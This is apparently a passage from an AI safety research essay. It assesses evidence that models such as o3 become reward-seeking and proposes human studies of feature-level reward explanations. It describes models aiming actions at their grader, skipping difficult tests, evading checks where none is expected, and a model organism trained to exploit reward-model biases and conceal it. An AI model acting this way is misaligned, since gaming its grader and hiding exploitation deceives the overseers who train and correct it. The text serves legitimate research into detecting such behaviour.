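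This is much better evidence about the source of a behaviour than a feature curve, because the team changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. However, it comes from a single training run. The steady preferences between the other parties are also weaker evidence than they seem, because better recall of the documents at later checkpoints would strengthen an existing preference, while one near zero would stay near zero. The team examined whether better recall or longer reasoning explained the rise and concluded that neither did.

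The method also doesn't locate the computation that makes the model side with the grader. Reading the model's written reasoning can help, but it isn't a reliable substitute. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

The effect may not be general, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, using checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. This is a reason to doubt Meinke's view that models now become reward-seeking "pretty convergently".

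Olmo may have had less opportunity or incentive to learn about graders than o3 did, so both results could be right. The test may also have missed reward-seeking in Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could just mean that the set-up didn't suit it. Researchers could check this by training a version of Olmo to please its grader and running the same test on it. If the test detects reward-seeking in that version, a gap near zero in the ordinary model would be much stronger evidence that the ordinary model isn't reward-seeking.

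How to correct a feature depends on whether it comes from habit or from reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues' shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a model that always skips difficult tests without considering how its work is scored. Penalising skipped tests might well break this habit. A reward-seeking model could instead learn from the same penalty that this grader checks for skipped tests, and keep skipping them wherever it expects no check. If researchers measured the feature only where the model expected the penalty, its curve would fall in both cases.

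### Whether the explanations help people

Go and colleagues write that separating the reward into features makes it easier for a person to understand why the policy produced its answers. They had no human participants, so they did not measure this benefit. It needs measuring because an accurate breakdown of the reward could still mislead a reader about the answer, as the Java example shows.

Researchers could show two groups of people the same pairs of answers and tell them which answer in each pair the reward scored higher, but give only one group the feature ratings. Both groups would then predict which answer scores higher in new pairs, without any ratings. If the ratings help people learn how the reward works, the group that saw them should predict more accurately. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 predictions per group if all were independent, and more if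 each person made many predictions.

Researchers would need a separate test of whether the ratings help people find errors, because ratings that help people predict the reward could make them worse at judging the answers. Someone who sees a 10 for factual accuracy may not check the facts. Researchers could give people answers with known errors, including some answers that GPT-3.5 had rated as accurate, and compare how many errors they caught with and without the ratings.

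Researchers could also test whether feature curves help people investigate a whole model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise in which four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. That exercise didn't test feature-level explanations, but researchers could do so with the replica of the model released with the paper. They could give feature curves to half of the teams investigating the replica and compare how many of the exploited biases each half identified.
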